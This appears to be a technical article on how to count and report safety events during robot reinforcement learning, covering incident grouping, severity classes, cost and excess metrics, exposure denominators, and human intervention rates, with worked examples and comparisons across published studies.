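In the simulated condition with the most violations, Joy's program sent the arm towards positions beyond its reach. The monitor made 124 raw detections, which the grouping reduced to two incidents lasting 602 steps in total. Joy repeated the count with closing windows of 1, 5, 10, 15, 30 and 60 steps and found two incidents each time. Joy attributes this to the violations continuing for hundreds of steps without interruption.

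The figures do not quite fit this explanation. If the monitor checked every step, as the paper says, 602 uninterrupted unsafe steps should have produced at least 602 detections. The 124 detections are about one for every five steps, so the monitor may have recorded its results less often than it ran. With a one-step window, unrecorded steps could look safe and split one incident into many. A log should include how often the monitor checks and how often it saves the result.

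The window matters when a signal repeatedly crosses its safety threshold. A gripper bouncing on a table, or a robot rocking around its tilt threshold, produces short unsafe stretches with short gaps between them. These stretches merge into one event if the window is longer than the gaps, and count separately if it is shorter. Joy's violations apparently had no such gaps, so the stable count doesn't show that the window would be unimportant for a bouncing gripper.

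A very long window can merge two separate falls. The team can base the window's length on how long the robot takes to resume normal operation, and repeat the count with shorter and longer windows as Joy did. Using two thresholds also reduces flickering. For example, an incident could begin when the tilt exceeds 30 degrees and end only when it drops below 20.

### One minute of data, three totals

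Suppose a four-legged robot practises walking for 60 seconds. Sensors record its tilt and height 20 times a second, and an automatic controller stands it up after each fall. The table lists every stretch in which the robot tilted by more than 30 degrees or its body height was below 10 centimetres.

| What happened | Tilt above 30° | Body below 10 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Stumbled and recovered | 4.0–4.6 s | never |
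| Rocked to one side twice | 11.0–11.3 s and 11.5–11.9 s | never |
| Fell on its side and stood up | 20.0–25.0 s | 20.3–25.4 s |
| Fell again after one step | 26.6–28.5 s | 26.8–29.0 s |
| Legs folded, body stayed level | never | 41.0–44.0 s |
| Stumbled and recovered | 52.0–52.5 s | never |

A team interested in balance might count each tilt above 30 degrees as a fall and treat the fall as over once the robot has stayed below that angle for half a second. The team would report five falls, because the two rocking movements are 0.2 seconds apart and count as one.

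A team concerned about impacts might count each drop below 10 centimetres, with the same half-second window. It would report three falls, leaving out the stumbles and adding the collapse in which the body stayed level.

A third team might count a robot as recovered only after it has stayed up for two seconds. With the height threshold and this longer window, the team would report two falls, because only 1.4 seconds separate the robot's fall onto its side from the next fall.

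All three definitions are reasonable, and the robot's behaviour is the same in each case. But if the totals of five and two appeared in different papers, readers might conclude that one robot was less than half as likely to fall. The tilt rule gives the most falls but the least unsafe time, since the robot spent 8.7 seconds above the tilt threshold and 10.3 seconds below the height threshold.

### Severity classes

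*Berkeley Humanoid* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports 38 outdoor falls of a 16-kilogram two-legged robot, including 15 on unpaved roads and 14 on grass, but only two hardware failures, which it attributes to loose screws and glue. After most falls, the team had the robot running again within three to five seconds. The policy came from simulation, and the robot fell during testing and debugging, not while learning on hardware. Still, the results show that the number of falls doesn't measure damage. The same 38 falls could have led to many repairs on a heavier or more fragile robot.

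A study can use severity classes to record this difference. Class 0 might be a near miss, class 1 an event after which the robot continued unaided, class 2 an event that required a person to inspect or reset the robot, class 3 an event that required a repair, and class 4 any injury to a person. Someone else can check these outcomes, so the classes are more reliable than labels such as "minor" and "serious".

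Outcomes also depend on luck, since the same swing of an arm can hit a cushion or a camera. A log is therefore more useful if it includes a physical measurement with each severity class, such as peak force or drop height. Some damage becomes visible only later, so if the team finds a crack a week after a fall, it should raise the severity class, keep the original entry, and record the date of the change.

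### Failures of the log

An impact may loosen a cable, so sensors can fail just when something goes wrong. Suppose both sensors in the 60-second example lost their connection from 26.5 to 29.5 seconds, and the program filled the gap by repeating the last measurement. The balance team would report four falls instead of five, and the impact team two instead of three. The log should mark missing data as missing, and the report should state how much time was lost. A team can then use video to find out what happened in the gap, or treat that time as unknown rather than safe.

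An automatic stop can also hide events. If a monitor cuts the motors when the robot tilts by 30 degrees and the recording stops at the same moment, the robot hits the floor after the last entry, so the height rule would register no fall. A separate recorder that keeps running through stops and resets avoids this problem.

Even a complete recording can leave the reason for a stop unclear. In *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), AI coding agents train eight two-armed robot stations without supervision. When a robot crosses a safety limit, the attempt counts as a failure and an automatic reset follows. The grippers also limit their own force, so that a bad contact leads to a "safe stall" instead of damage. These precautions are sensible, but a log that contains only successes and failures would not distinguish a robot that crossed a safety limit from one that missed the hole with a pin.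 A study needs to record why each episode ended, even if it also counts emergency stops separately.

Video helps with unclear cases, but counts made by hand can be wrong. The robot may block the camera's view, observers get tired, and someone who hopes a new method will work may be less likely to count a stumble. Two people can count the same recordings independently, using the written definition and without knowing which method was running, and the team can report how often they disagreed. The video and the sensors need a common clock, or the team may be unable to match a fall on video to its log entry.

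The saved definition should list each rule with its threshold, sensor, sampling rate, filter, permitted contacts and closing window, along with the severity classes and the treatment of missing data. The log should begin with the first pilot run, since failures before the main experiment matter too (Joy accounts for 169 earlier attempts separately). Training may produce an unexpected harm, such as a robot tangled in its own cable. The team can then add a rule for it and label the rule as a later addition, but can apply the rule to all earlier runs only if it has kept the raw sensor data.

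## Computing totals, rates and severity

A training log can cover hundreds of thousands of time steps, so researchers have to condense it into a few numbers, each of which leaves something out. For example, two runs can have the same total cost even though one robot badly exceeded its limit at the start and the other never exceeded it.

### Two runs with the same total

Suppose two robots each train for ten episodes of 100 steps. Every unsafe step has a cost of 1, and the cost limit d is 3 per episode. In run A, the first three episodes have costs of 12, 9 and 3, and the other seven have a cost of 0. In run B, the first four episodes have a cost of 3 each, and the other six have a cost of 2 each.

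In the formulas below, C_k is the cost of episode k, and Σ means the sum over all episodes.

| Measure | Formula | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative cost | Σ C_k | 24 | 24 |
| Cost rate | Σ C_k / total steps | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| Signed excess | Σ (C_k − d) | −6 | −6 |
| Positive excess | Σ max(0, C_k − d) | 15 | 0 |
| Share of time in violation | unsafe steps / total steps | 2.4% | 2.4% |
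| Episodes with any violation | episodes with C_k > 0 / all episodes | 30% | 100% |
| Cost of the last episode | C_10 | 0 | 2 |

Run B stayed within the limit in every episode, while run A exceeded it twice. But run A's final policy caused no unsafe steps, and run B's still caused two per episode. Someone concerned about safety during training would prefer run B, and someone about to deploy the trained robot would prefer run A. Four of the seven measures have the same value for both runs.

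### Cumulative cost and cost rate

Cumulative cost measures how much unsafe operation occurred during training, which matters to the people who repair the robot. Because it never decreases during a run, it favours short runs. A run that stops after three episodes will usually have a lower cumulative cost than one that continues for a thousand, even if the longer run is much safer per step.

Ray and colleagues proposed the cost rate together with Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move around hazards and fragile objects. Some earlier studies had counted unsafe states throughout training, and others had compared cost curves by eye, preferring those with fewer and smaller spikes. Ray and colleagues call their choice "potentially controversial" but argue that a lower rate means fewer unsafe things happened, that a rate is more intuitive than a total, and that it allows comparisons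 between runs of different lengths. The rate also includes unsafe steps within the limit, which they consider right because equal sums of cost typically mean equal risk.

The first of these arguments holds only if the runs are equally long. If run A continued for another 90 episodes without an unsafe step, its cost rate would drop from 0.024 to 0.0024, even though it still had 24 unsafe steps. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a bad start can be averaged out over a much longer run, and that a run whose cost swings widely can have the same rate as a steady one. Researchers can avoid the problem of unequal length by comparing all runs after the same number of steps.

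The cost rate over training can differ greatly from that of the final policy. *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports both for several algorithms in simulation, with five seeds each. The table shows two of the paper's six tasks. In one, a cart must balance a pole without letting it swing too fast. In the other, a four-legged robot must run within a speed limit.

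| Algorithm | Pole: final policy | Pole: whole training | Running: final policy | Running: whole training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 (no safety measures) | 12.89% | 20.01% | 95.34% | 62.56% |
| Recovery RL | 0.10% | 16.63% | 15.10% | 8.25% |
| Lagrangian | 0.03% | 9.05% | 27.17% | 8.01% |
| Unrolling Safety Layer | 0.00% | 1.77% | 0.63% | 0.63% |

Recovery RL's final policy for the pole was unsafe in one step out of a thousand, but about 16,600 of its roughly 100,000 training steps were unsafe. Reporting only the final policy would make Recovery RL look almost as safe as the Unrolling Safety Layer, the method Zhang and colleagues propose, which caused about a tenth as many unsafe steps during training.

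In the running task, by contrast, three of the four algorithms produce final policies that are less safe than the training average. This is probably because a robot has to learn to run before it can break a speed limit. A low cost rate over training may therefore mean only that the robot spent much of the time unable to do anything dangerous.

The two measures can also rank algorithms differently. Ray and colleagues tested PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, which extend the standard algorithms PPO and TRPO with a penalty that grows while the robot violates the constraint. They divided each result by that of PPO without a penalty and averaged over 18 tasks. The final policies from TRPO-Lagrangian exceeded the cost limit by 1.8% of PPO's excess, and those from PPO-Lagrangian by 2.6%. Over all of training, though, TRPO-Lagrangian had the higher cost rate, at 26.5% of PPO's compared with 24.5%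 for PPO-Lagrangian. Both differences are small, and with three seeds per task they may be due to chance.

Fractions of this kind also change when the baseline changes. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023), a later set of simulated benchmarks, divides each algorithm's cost and cost rate by those of TRPO. When stationary hazards were replaced with ones that move towards the robot, most of the algorithms appeared to become safer, but TRPO's own cost had risen considerably. If TRPO's cost rises from 10 to 40 while another algorithm's rises from 5 to 12, the second algorithm's normalised cost falls from 0.5 to 0.3, even though the robot is unsafe more than twice as often. A paper that reports a normalised cost should print the raw cost next to it.

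### Excess over the cost limit

A cost limit permits some unsafe steps, so researchers may want to know by how much a run exceeded it. Signed excess is the sum of cost minus limit over all episodes, so episodes below the limit contribute negative values. For run A, this gives 9 + 6 + 0 − 21 = −6.

Signed excess contains almost the same information as the cost rate. Ray and colleagues point out that the average training episode satisfied the constraint if

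ρ · T ≤ d,

where ρ is the cost rate and T is the average episode length. Multiplying both sides by the number of episodes turns this into the condition that signed excess is at most zero. In both example runs, ρ · T is 0.024 × 100 = 2.4, which is below the limit of 3. The average episode of run A therefore satisfied the constraint, although its first episode cost four times the limit.

The running total for run A rises to 15 after two episodes, stays there for the third, and then drops by 3 with each safe episode, reaching zero after episode 8. Any run can reach zero this way if it continues long enough with a policy that stays below the limit.

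Positive excess prevents this by including only the episodes above the limit. It is 15 for run A, no matter how long the robot continues safely, and 0 for run B. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs* is one of several theoretical papers that define both sums.

 As that 2025 paper explains, positive excess does not let largely safe policies later in training make up for large violations in early episodes.

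The distinction between positive and signed excess affects what theorists can guarantee about an algorithm. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) analyses four algorithms for learning under constraints. Two of them use optimistic cost estimates to solve a constrained planning problem before each episode, and the paper proves an upper bound on their positive excess. The other two use the Lagrangian approach, in which a penalty weight rises after violations and falls when the robot is safe. For these, Efroni and colleagues could bound only the signed excess, which allows errors to cancel out. They left open whether a stronger guarantee was possible.

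Many practical algorithms use the Lagrangian approach, including the one used to train the Minitaur to walk in 2020. Their cost can swing above and below the limit during training. According to the documentation of OmniSafe, a software library for safe reinforcement learning, PPO-Lagrangian often oscillates strongly because good initial values and learning rates are hard to set. Signed excess is least informative for these algorithms because the swings below the limit offset those above it.

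Later theory has produced stronger guarantees. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) compares how different algorithms' bounds on positive excess grow with the number of episodes, T. Some bounds grow roughly as √T, so a hundred times as many episodes would raise them tenfold. Two earlier algorithms that also guarantee that the last policy is close to the best safe one have bounds of about T^0.93 and T^(6/7), which the same increase in episodes would raise 72-fold and 52-fold. The paper's new algorithm keeps the bound nearly constant by starting with a stricter limit than the real one and relaxing it as data accumulate. These results apply to problems with a finite list of states and actions, so they do not carry over directly to a walking robot with continuous joint angles.

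Ray and colleagues disagree with Zuo and colleagues about which costs matter. Ray and colleagues object to measures that ignore cost below the limit, because an unsafe step carries the same risk whether or not the episode stays within the limit. Zuo and colleagues argue that some harm cannot be averaged out, as in automated anaesthesia, where a few severe breaches may injure a patient irreversibly. The choice of measure depends on what the limit represents. If each unsafe step is a contact that might crack a casing, runs A and B were equally dangerous, and cumulative cost is the better measure. If the limit is the point at which a motor overheats, and the motor cools between episodes, only run A did any damage, and positive excess is better.

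Exceeding the limit can also make the reward look better. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) shows that a program choosing between controllers can outperform the best safe policy only in rounds where it exceeds its safety budget. A high average reward may therefore come partly from unsafe episodes. A study can check this by also reporting the reward from episodes within the limit.

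Positive excess measured on a robot can be well above its theoretical value, because the theory uses each policy's expected cost, while the robot yields only the cost that actually occurred, which varies by chance. Suppose the limit is 3 per episode and a policy costs 0 or 6 with equal probability. Its expected cost is 3, so its theoretical excess is zero. In 100 real episodes, however, about 50 would exceed the limit by 3, and the observed positive excess would be about 150. The observed sum fairly describes what the robot did, but it should not be compared with a theoretical bound.

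### Time in violation and episodes with any violation

The share of time in violation is the number of unsafe steps divided by all steps. It equals the cost rate when each unsafe step has a cost of 1, as in runs A and B, but the two differ when a step can have a higher cost. If a robot tilts too far and hits a wall in the same step, a program that adds the costs records 2, while the share of time in violation counts the step once. Safety Gym can be set to add the costs or to record 1 for any unsafe step, so a paper has to state which setting it used.

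The share of time spent in violation is easy to understand, but it does not distinguish slight violations from severe ones. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues, 2026) reports this measure for a simulated four-legged robot with an arm. The learned policy spent up to ten times less time violating its soft constraints than a policy trained without constraints, and it never violated the hard ones. During training, any violation of a hard constraint removes all later reward in the episode. A violation of a soft constraint removes it only with some probability, which is lower for smaller violations. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues therefore expect some violations to remain, because a small one can bring enough extra reward to outweigh the risk. To judge such a result, readers need to know the size of the violations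 as well as their duration.

Other researchers ask how likely an episode is to contain any violation, which is the natural question if a single collision would be serious. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, introduced earlier, explains how a limit on this probability relates to a limit on expected cost.

 If each unsafe step costs 1, then

P(any violation) ≤ E[number of unsafe steps],

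because every episode with a violation has at least one unsafe step. To ensure that at most 10% of episodes contain a violation, a designer could thus set the cost limit to 0.1. A limit of 3 offers no such protection, and in run B every episode contained a violation.

A policy can meet a limit on the probability of a violation but exceed the same limit on expected cost. If one episode in ten contains a violation and each of those episodes has 12 unsafe steps, the expected cost is 1.2. The policy meets a 10% limit on the probability of a violation, but its expected cost is 12 times a limit of 0.1. Limiting expected cost is therefore a safe substitute for limiting the probability of a violation, but it can be much stricter than necessary.

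In its experiments, *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses a smoothed version of the cost for training, because learning tended to stall when the probability was used directly. The paper suggests that a signal showing only whether an episode was safe may be too sparse to learn from. It still plots the share of training episodes with at least one violation. Other studies can also report this share, even if their algorithms optimise a different measure.

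The probability that an episode contains any violation depends heavily on the episode's length. If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of being unsafe, about 10% of 100-step episodes and 63% of 1,000-step episodes will contain a violation. Readers can therefore compare this measure between two studies only if their episodes are equally long. The measure also counts an episode with one unsafe step the same as an episode with 50 unsafe steps.

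### How long and how severe

None of the measures so far depends on whether the unsafe steps in an episode occurred together or separately. Twelve separate steps might be brief touches, while twelve in a row might mean that the robot kept pushing against a wall. Eckel and colleagues, who compared two paths with similar total cost, proposed the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC) to capture this difference. For each episode, let L_k be the length of the longest unbroken stretch of unsafe steps. EMCC is the expected value of L_k, which a study can estimate by averaging over its N episodes:

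EMCC ≈ (L_1 + L_2 + … + L_N) / N.

A tail version averages only the worst episodes, such as the worst 20%. The table shows both versions for runs A and B, first when each episode's unsafe steps are consecutive and then when at least one safe step separates any two of them.

| Run and arrangement | EMCC | Average of the worst 20% |
|---|---|---|
| A, consecutive | 2.4 | 10.5 |
| A, scattered | 0.3 | 1 |
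| B, consecutive | 2.4 | 3 |
| B, scattered | 1.0 | 1 |

The values in the earlier table don't depend on whether the unsafe steps are consecutive or scattered, but EMCC does. If they were consecutive in one run and scattered in the other, EMCC would rank the run with scattered steps as safer, whether that was run A or run B. If they were consecutive in both, EMCC would be 2.4 for both runs, and only the tail version would show that run A had much longer unsafe stretches.

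EMCC uses only the longest stretch of unsafe steps in each episode, so an episode with one 12-step stretch has the same value as an episode with five of them. A single safe reading can also split a stretch in two. A study can prevent this by applying the same closing window it uses to group unsafe steps into incidents. Studies should also convert EMCC to seconds when control frequencies differ, because 12 steps last 0.24 seconds at 50 steps per second and 0.6 seconds at 20.

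EMCC is not useful if the first unsafe step ends the episode. In the UR3 experiments described earlier, every collision ended the episode, so no run of unsafe steps could be longer than one. EMCC would equal the share of episodes with a collision, and a gentle touch would count as much as a hard blow.

Total cost reflects how hard a robot hits something only if the cost of each step depends on the force. A study could set each step's cost to the number of newtons above the force limit. But adding these costs mixes intensity with duration. Ten steps at 5 newtons above the limit and one step at 50 newtons above it both total 50, though the second is more likely to break something. Reporting the peak force and duration of each incident separates intensity from duration.

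A study should list the number of events in each severity class and not add or average the class numbers, which are only labels. With the classes suggested earlier, ten falls from which the robot continued unaided (class 1) and one that required a repair (class 3) would add up to 13, the same total as thirteen class 1 falls.

### Choosing the exposure

Researchers turn a count of events into a rate by dividing it by exposure, which they can measure in steps, robot time, elapsed time, distance or episodes. The choice of measure can change the rate considerably. In the flat-ground runs of Ha and colleagues, about 40 minutes of robot time took an hour and a half of elapsed time, so the run with two manual resets had about 1.3 resets per hour of elapsed time, or 3 per hour of robot time.

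The ratio of robot time to elapsed time also varies within the study. On the mattress, the robot took 200,000 steps in 5.5 hours. If that step count covers both policies, the robot time was about 67 minutes, a fifth of the elapsed time, compared with almost half on flat ground. If the robot had fallen 20 times on each surface, the fall rate on flat ground would be 3.7 times the rate on the mattress per hour of elapsed time, but only 1.7 times per hour of robot time.

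Elapsed time is also a problem when the robot needs time to recover, because each fall lengthens the period over which falls are averaged. The Minitaur took at least 12 seconds to stand up. The table shows how this delay would affect the fall rate of a robot that practises for 40 minutes and pauses only to stand up.

| Falls | Robot time | Elapsed time | Falls per hour of robot time | Falls per hour of elapsed time |
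|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 minutes | 50 minutes | 75 | 60 |
| 200 | 40 minutes | 80 minutes | 300 | 150 |

The second robot falls four times as often while practising, but its rate per hour of elapsed time is only 2.5 times as high. Standing up takes this robot 12 seconds each time, so its rate per elapsed hour could never exceed 300, however often it fell. Using elapsed time therefore understates the fall rate most for the robots that fall most often.

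Robot time is usually the best choice for comparing how dangerous different policies are. Elapsed time is better for planning, such as estimating how many falls a laboratory should expect in an afternoon. It also suits dangers that continue between episodes, such as a person walking up to an arm that is returning to its starting position.

Steps are convenient for comparing algorithms on the same robot at the same control frequency, but they can mislead in comparisons between robots. If a robot spends 2% of its time tilted too far, its cost rate is 0.02 whether the policy acts 20 or 50 times a second, but an hour of practice produces 2.5 times as much cumulative cost at the higher frequency. If a robot falls ten times an hour, however, its rate of falls per step is 60% lower at 50 steps per second than at 20, even though its behaviour is the same.

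Distance is a good denominator for robots whose task is to get somewhere. Suppose one robot walks 200 metres in an hour and falls ten times, while another shuffles 20 metres in the same time and falls four times. The second robot has the lower rate per hour, but it falls every 5 metres on average, while the first falls every 20. Distance works badly at the start of training, when the robot hardly moves. The Minitaur usually needed 10 to 20 episodes before it moved one centimetre in the desired direction, so a few early falls would produce a misleadingly high rate per metre.

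Episodes are a reasonable unit for tasks with separate attempts, such as inserting a peg, if the attempts last about the same time. Whatever the main unit, readers can calculate the other rates if a paper gives the raw count, steps, control frequency, robot time and elapsed time. Rates do not show how much training the robot needed, which measures such as falls-to-success are meant to show.

### Averages that hide individual runs

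Papers often plot the cost of each episode averaged over several seeds. Such a curve can stay below the limit throughout even if every single run exceeds it. Suppose that five runs last five episodes each, with a cost limit of 3. Each run costs 10 in one episode and 1 in each of the others, but the expensive episode is the first in one run, the second in another, and so on. The average in every episode is

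(10 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 2.8.

The curve is flat and just below the limit, although every robot had an episode whose cost was more than three times the limit.

A shaded band around the curve helps only a little. In this example, a band of one standard error (1.8) would reach up to 4.6. Readers could infer from it that some runs may have exceeded the limit, but not that one of them reached 10. Smoothing the curve over several episodes can hide violations even within a single run. Run A averages 2.4 over all ten episodes, which hides the 12 at the beginning.

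The solution is to calculate each measure for every run before summarising the results. In the example, each run has a positive excess of 7, so the average is also 7, whereas calculating positive excess from the averaged curve would give zero. With five seeds, there is also room to plot each run as a thin line and list its highest cost.

Researchers can also show the distribution of costs across all training episodes, as OmniSafe does for several algorithms. Its plots cover five seeds and mark the cost limit, so readers can see what share of episodes exceeded it. But the plots leave out values more than three standard deviations from the mean, which can remove the episodes that matter most for safety. For example, if 495 episodes cost 2 and five cost 50, the mean is about 2.5 and the standard deviation about 4.8. The cut-off is about 17, so the plot would leave out all five dangerous episodes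 and show no cost above 2. Researchers may have good reasons to remove a value, such as a broken sensor, but an unusually high cost alone is not one.

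## Counting interventions, resets and emergency stops

When a robot arm learns on hardware, a person usually watches it and takes over when something seems to be going wrong. This prevents some collisions, which therefore don't appear in the log. Many studies report how much a person intervened. A low figure can be evidence of safe learning, but it also depends on which actions the study counts as interventions, how it calculates the rate and what instructions the operator follows.

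### Five counts that papers merge

| Count | Example | What it may indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover to prevent harm | the operator steers the gripper away from a camera | danger, in the operator's judgement |
| Takeover to help with the task | the operator lines up a plug after the robot has missed the socket for ten seconds | slow learning |
| Manual reset | someone puts the plug back in its holder | often just the end of an episode |
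| Emergency stop by a person | someone presses the stop button | danger or a false alarm |
| Automatic stop | the arm halts because a joint torque is too high | a limit was exceeded |

Studies often count interventions that prevent danger together with those that help the robot learn. In HIL-SERL, a widely used method for training robot arms, an operator takes over and corrects the robot with a 3D mouse, a hand-held device for steering the gripper. According to *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which introduced the method, takeovers are crucial when the policy leads the robot into an unrecoverable or undesirable state, or when the robot is stuck in behaviour that it would take a long time to escape without help. Only the first situation suggests danger.

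Before designing an automatic replacement for HIL-SERL operators, Liu et al. examined why the operators step in. They found that the arm may oscillate around one spot, keep moving away from its target, risk hitting an obstacle, or get stuck near the target. All of these except the risk of hitting an obstacle are mainly failures to make progress.

The number of manual resets can also mislead. In some HIL-SERL tasks the robot returns to its starting position by itself, while in others a person resets the task before every episode, so the number of resets is little more than a count of episodes. The number was more informative in the Minitaur study by Ha and colleagues, where the robot normally continued without help. A study should count routine resets separately from those that follow a failure.

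Papers need to count emergency stops separately because an intervention rate may not include them. If the rate is the share of steps under human control, an emergency stop doesn't raise it, since nobody steers the robot afterwards. An operator could press the stop button fifty times in a run and the intervention rate could still be zero.

A success rate can also leave out how often the operator stopped the robot. In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a method called WHIRL to train a robotic hand with 16 joints on five tasks. When they tested the final policies, the operator could stop the robot but not correct it. They counted timeouts, dropped objects and departures from the workspace as failures. On the longest task, the policy succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts, but the paper does not say whether the operator had to stop the robot in any of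 the three failed attempts.

Some safeguards limit a robot's motion without stopping it or handing over control. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), for example, restricts every commanded motion of a robot arm to a safe box. Commands that point outside the box should be counted as near misses, not interventions.

### Three ways to calculate the rate

Once a study has decided which takeovers to include, it can calculate at least three rates:

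- step rate = steps under human control / all steps
- episode rate = episodes with at least one takeover / all episodes
- takeover frequency = number of takeovers / exposure

Suppose three methods each train for ten episodes of 100 steps. Under method A, the operator takes over once in each of three episodes, for 80 steps each time. Under method B, the operator takes over once in each of six episodes, for 10 steps each time. Under method C, the operator takes over four times in each of two episodes, for 15 steps each time.

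| Measure | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step rate | 24% | 6% | 12% |
| Episode rate | 30% | 60% | 20% |
| Takeovers in ten episodes | 3 | 6 | 8 |

Each method looks best on one measure. Method A has fewer takeovers and fewer affected episodes than method B, but its operator spends four times as long in control. The step rate best reflects the operator's workload, while the number of takeovers is closer to the number of times something seemed wrong.

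The choice of measure also matters in real data. Teegavarapu and colleagues trained a two-armed robot to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack. The operator took over 36 times and controlled 25.2% of the steps with the comparison method, versus 17 times and 18.1% with their own method, Q-OIL. The number of takeovers fell by 53%, but the share of steps the operator controlled fell by 28%. If the two runs were equally long, the average takeover lasted about one and a half times as long with Q-OIL.

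Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026), in *I3L*, separately report the number of takeovers, their duration and the share of steps under human control. They also show how many episodes needed no takeover. Their robots learn by imitating human corrections rather than by reinforcement learning, but the measures would work equally well for reinforcement learning.

Their equipment also shows why a study must define when a takeover ends. The operator takes control by touching a grip and returns it by letting go. Control returns only after a short delay, so a brief loss of contact doesn't end the takeover. Without the delay, one correction with a loose grip could count as several, so a study with other equipment needs a closing window like the one for incidents.

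Even the step rate has two versions, which can differ when episodes vary in length. A study can divide all human-controlled steps by all steps, or calculate the share for each episode and average the shares. Suppose nine episodes each succeed after 50 steps without help, and a tenth lasts 300 steps, half of them under human control. The pooled rate is 150/750, or 20%. The average of the ten shares is 5%, because the long, difficult episode counts no more than a short, easy one.

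*ReF-HIL* (2026), which compares ways of learning from human corrections on five manipulation tasks, averages the episode shares. The pooled rate is better for estimating the operator's total workload. The average is reasonable for describing a typical episode, but it is not comparable with another study's pooled rate.

### What recent studies report

*UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a pooled rate, dividing intervention steps by all steps across three training runs. The system of the same name detects attempts that have stopped making progress and guides the robot back to a more promising state. Over five tasks, the human intervention rate averaged 14.6% with UniIntervene and 34.3% with HIL-SERL alone.

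The paper describes this as 57% fewer human interventions, but the 57% is the relative drop in the share of steps under human control. The number of takeovers may have fallen by a larger or smaller percentage, and this figure does not show how many takeovers prevented harm.

HIL-SERL's original evaluation instead used the share of human-controlled steps in each episode and plotted a running average over 20 episodes. Yin and colleagues used a shorter window of five episodes and weighted episodes by their length:

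ρ_k = (u_{k−4} + … + u_k) / (T_{k−4} + … + T_k).

Here u_i is the number of human-controlled steps in episode i, and T_i is the episode's total number of steps. The paper's appendix also gives the unsmoothed value for every episode, so readers can check what the averaging removes. Other studies could easily do the same.

The paper's main figure for operator workload is less informative. WHIRL reduced workload by "up to 84%" on a task in which the robot had to pull open a drawer. The fraction of time the operator controlled the robot fell from 0.113 with the comparison method to 0.018 with WHIRL, but both values cover only the last five episodes. Each episode lasts at most 450 steps, or 22.5 seconds, so the operator controlled the robot for at most about 13 seconds over those five episodes with the comparison method and about 2 seconds with WHIRL.

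This is useful evidence that the robot needed less help at the end of training. The paper's conclusion suggests that the operator did 84% less work over the whole run, but showing that would require adding up the human-controlled steps from the first episode onwards. Each method also had only one run per task, so part of the difference may be due to chance.

Rates from different studies are hard to compare even when the robots and tasks appear similar. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) develops a successor to UniIntervene and tests it on the same model of robot arm. Two tasks have the same names in both papers.

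| Task and method | Human rate in *UniIntervene* | Human rate in *UniIntervene++* |
|---|---|---|
| Tube insertion, HIL-SERL | 30.2% | 39.65% |
| Tube insertion, UniIntervene | 15.8% | 15.80% |
| Wiping a whiteboard, HIL-SERL | 30.5% | 63.11% |
| Wiping a whiteboard, UniIntervene | 10.9% | 10.90% |

HIL-SERL needed about twice as much help with the whiteboard in the second paper as in the first, while UniIntervene's rates were the same in both, so UniIntervene's advantage over HIL-SERL on this task grows from 64% to 83%. Lin and colleagues do not explain the difference. It could come from a change in the task, the operator or the operator's habits, or from reusing the older UniIntervene results next to new HIL-SERL runs.

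### When an automatic helper takes over

UniIntervene++ has two automatic helpers. One steers the gripper towards a path from a successful demonstration, and the other carries out a programmed plan for the task. A scheduler learns when to use each helper and when to leave the learning policy in control. A person can still override all of them.

The average human intervention rate was 0.77%, compared with 54.03% for HIL-SERL. Lin and colleagues also report the share of steps under any intervention, human or automatic, which was 56.04%. The learning policy was therefore in control for about 44% of training steps, compared with about 46% under HIL-SERL, where only a person intervened.

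The learner thus needed about as much help in both systems, but with UniIntervene++ almost all of it came from software. This saves labour, as Lin and colleagues say, but it does not show that the learner became safer, because replacing a person with software does not change what the policy would have done without help.

The remaining human interventions may matter more than their low rate suggests. Lin and colleagues report that these interventions occurred mainly early in training, when the policy could enter unsafe states. In the shortest run, plugging in a USB connector, the operator intervened in 0.96% of about 18,000 steps, or roughly 170 steps (17 seconds). The rate would be the same whether the operator prevented one collision or a dozen in that time.

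Designers also influence how often an automatic helper steps in. UniIntervene++ penalizes its scheduler for each use of a helper and regularly sets aside periods in which neither helper may act. Changing the penalty or the length of these periods could change the rate of automatic interventions even if the policy stayed the same.

A trend within one run is more informative. In a ring-moving task, the learning policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% during training, while its success rate in tests without help rose from zero to 88%. Those tests matter because a rising share alone could mean only that the scheduler had become more permissive.

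An automatic helper can also create danger. Liu et al. guided their robot along a demonstrated path and used a separate recovery mechanism when it got stuck. With guidance but no recovery mechanism, the robot learned less well than it did without guidance, which they attribute to the guidance leading it into states close to failure. Safety events while a helper has control therefore belong in the log, with a note of which controller was acting.

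### Does the rate measure safety?

If people mainly took over to prevent harm, a falling intervention rate would be reasonable evidence that the robot was becoming safer. Teegavarapu and colleagues tested when people step in by having eight participants supervise a simulated robot arm on three tasks, which produced 24 training runs and about 200,000 recorded steps. They also trained a reference policy for each task to estimate how good each action was and how close the robot was to success.

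The participants tended to take over after periods when the robot had stopped getting closer to success or had moved further away. Its immediate action was about equally good whether or not they were intervening.

The researchers then tried to predict interventions in data they had set aside. A rule based on lack of progress did best, identifying 61% of the intervention steps, compared with 45% for a rule based on poor actions and 8% for random guesses. However, only 17.5% of the steps it flagged were actual interventions, so lack of progress leaves much of the participants' behaviour unexplained.

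The study has two limitations as evidence about safety. Participants intervened when they judged the robot's behaviour unsuccessful or its progress insufficient, so the finding may partly reflect how they understood their role. The arm was also simulated and could not break anything, whereas someone standing next to a real arm may react much sooner to a fast movement towards a camera.

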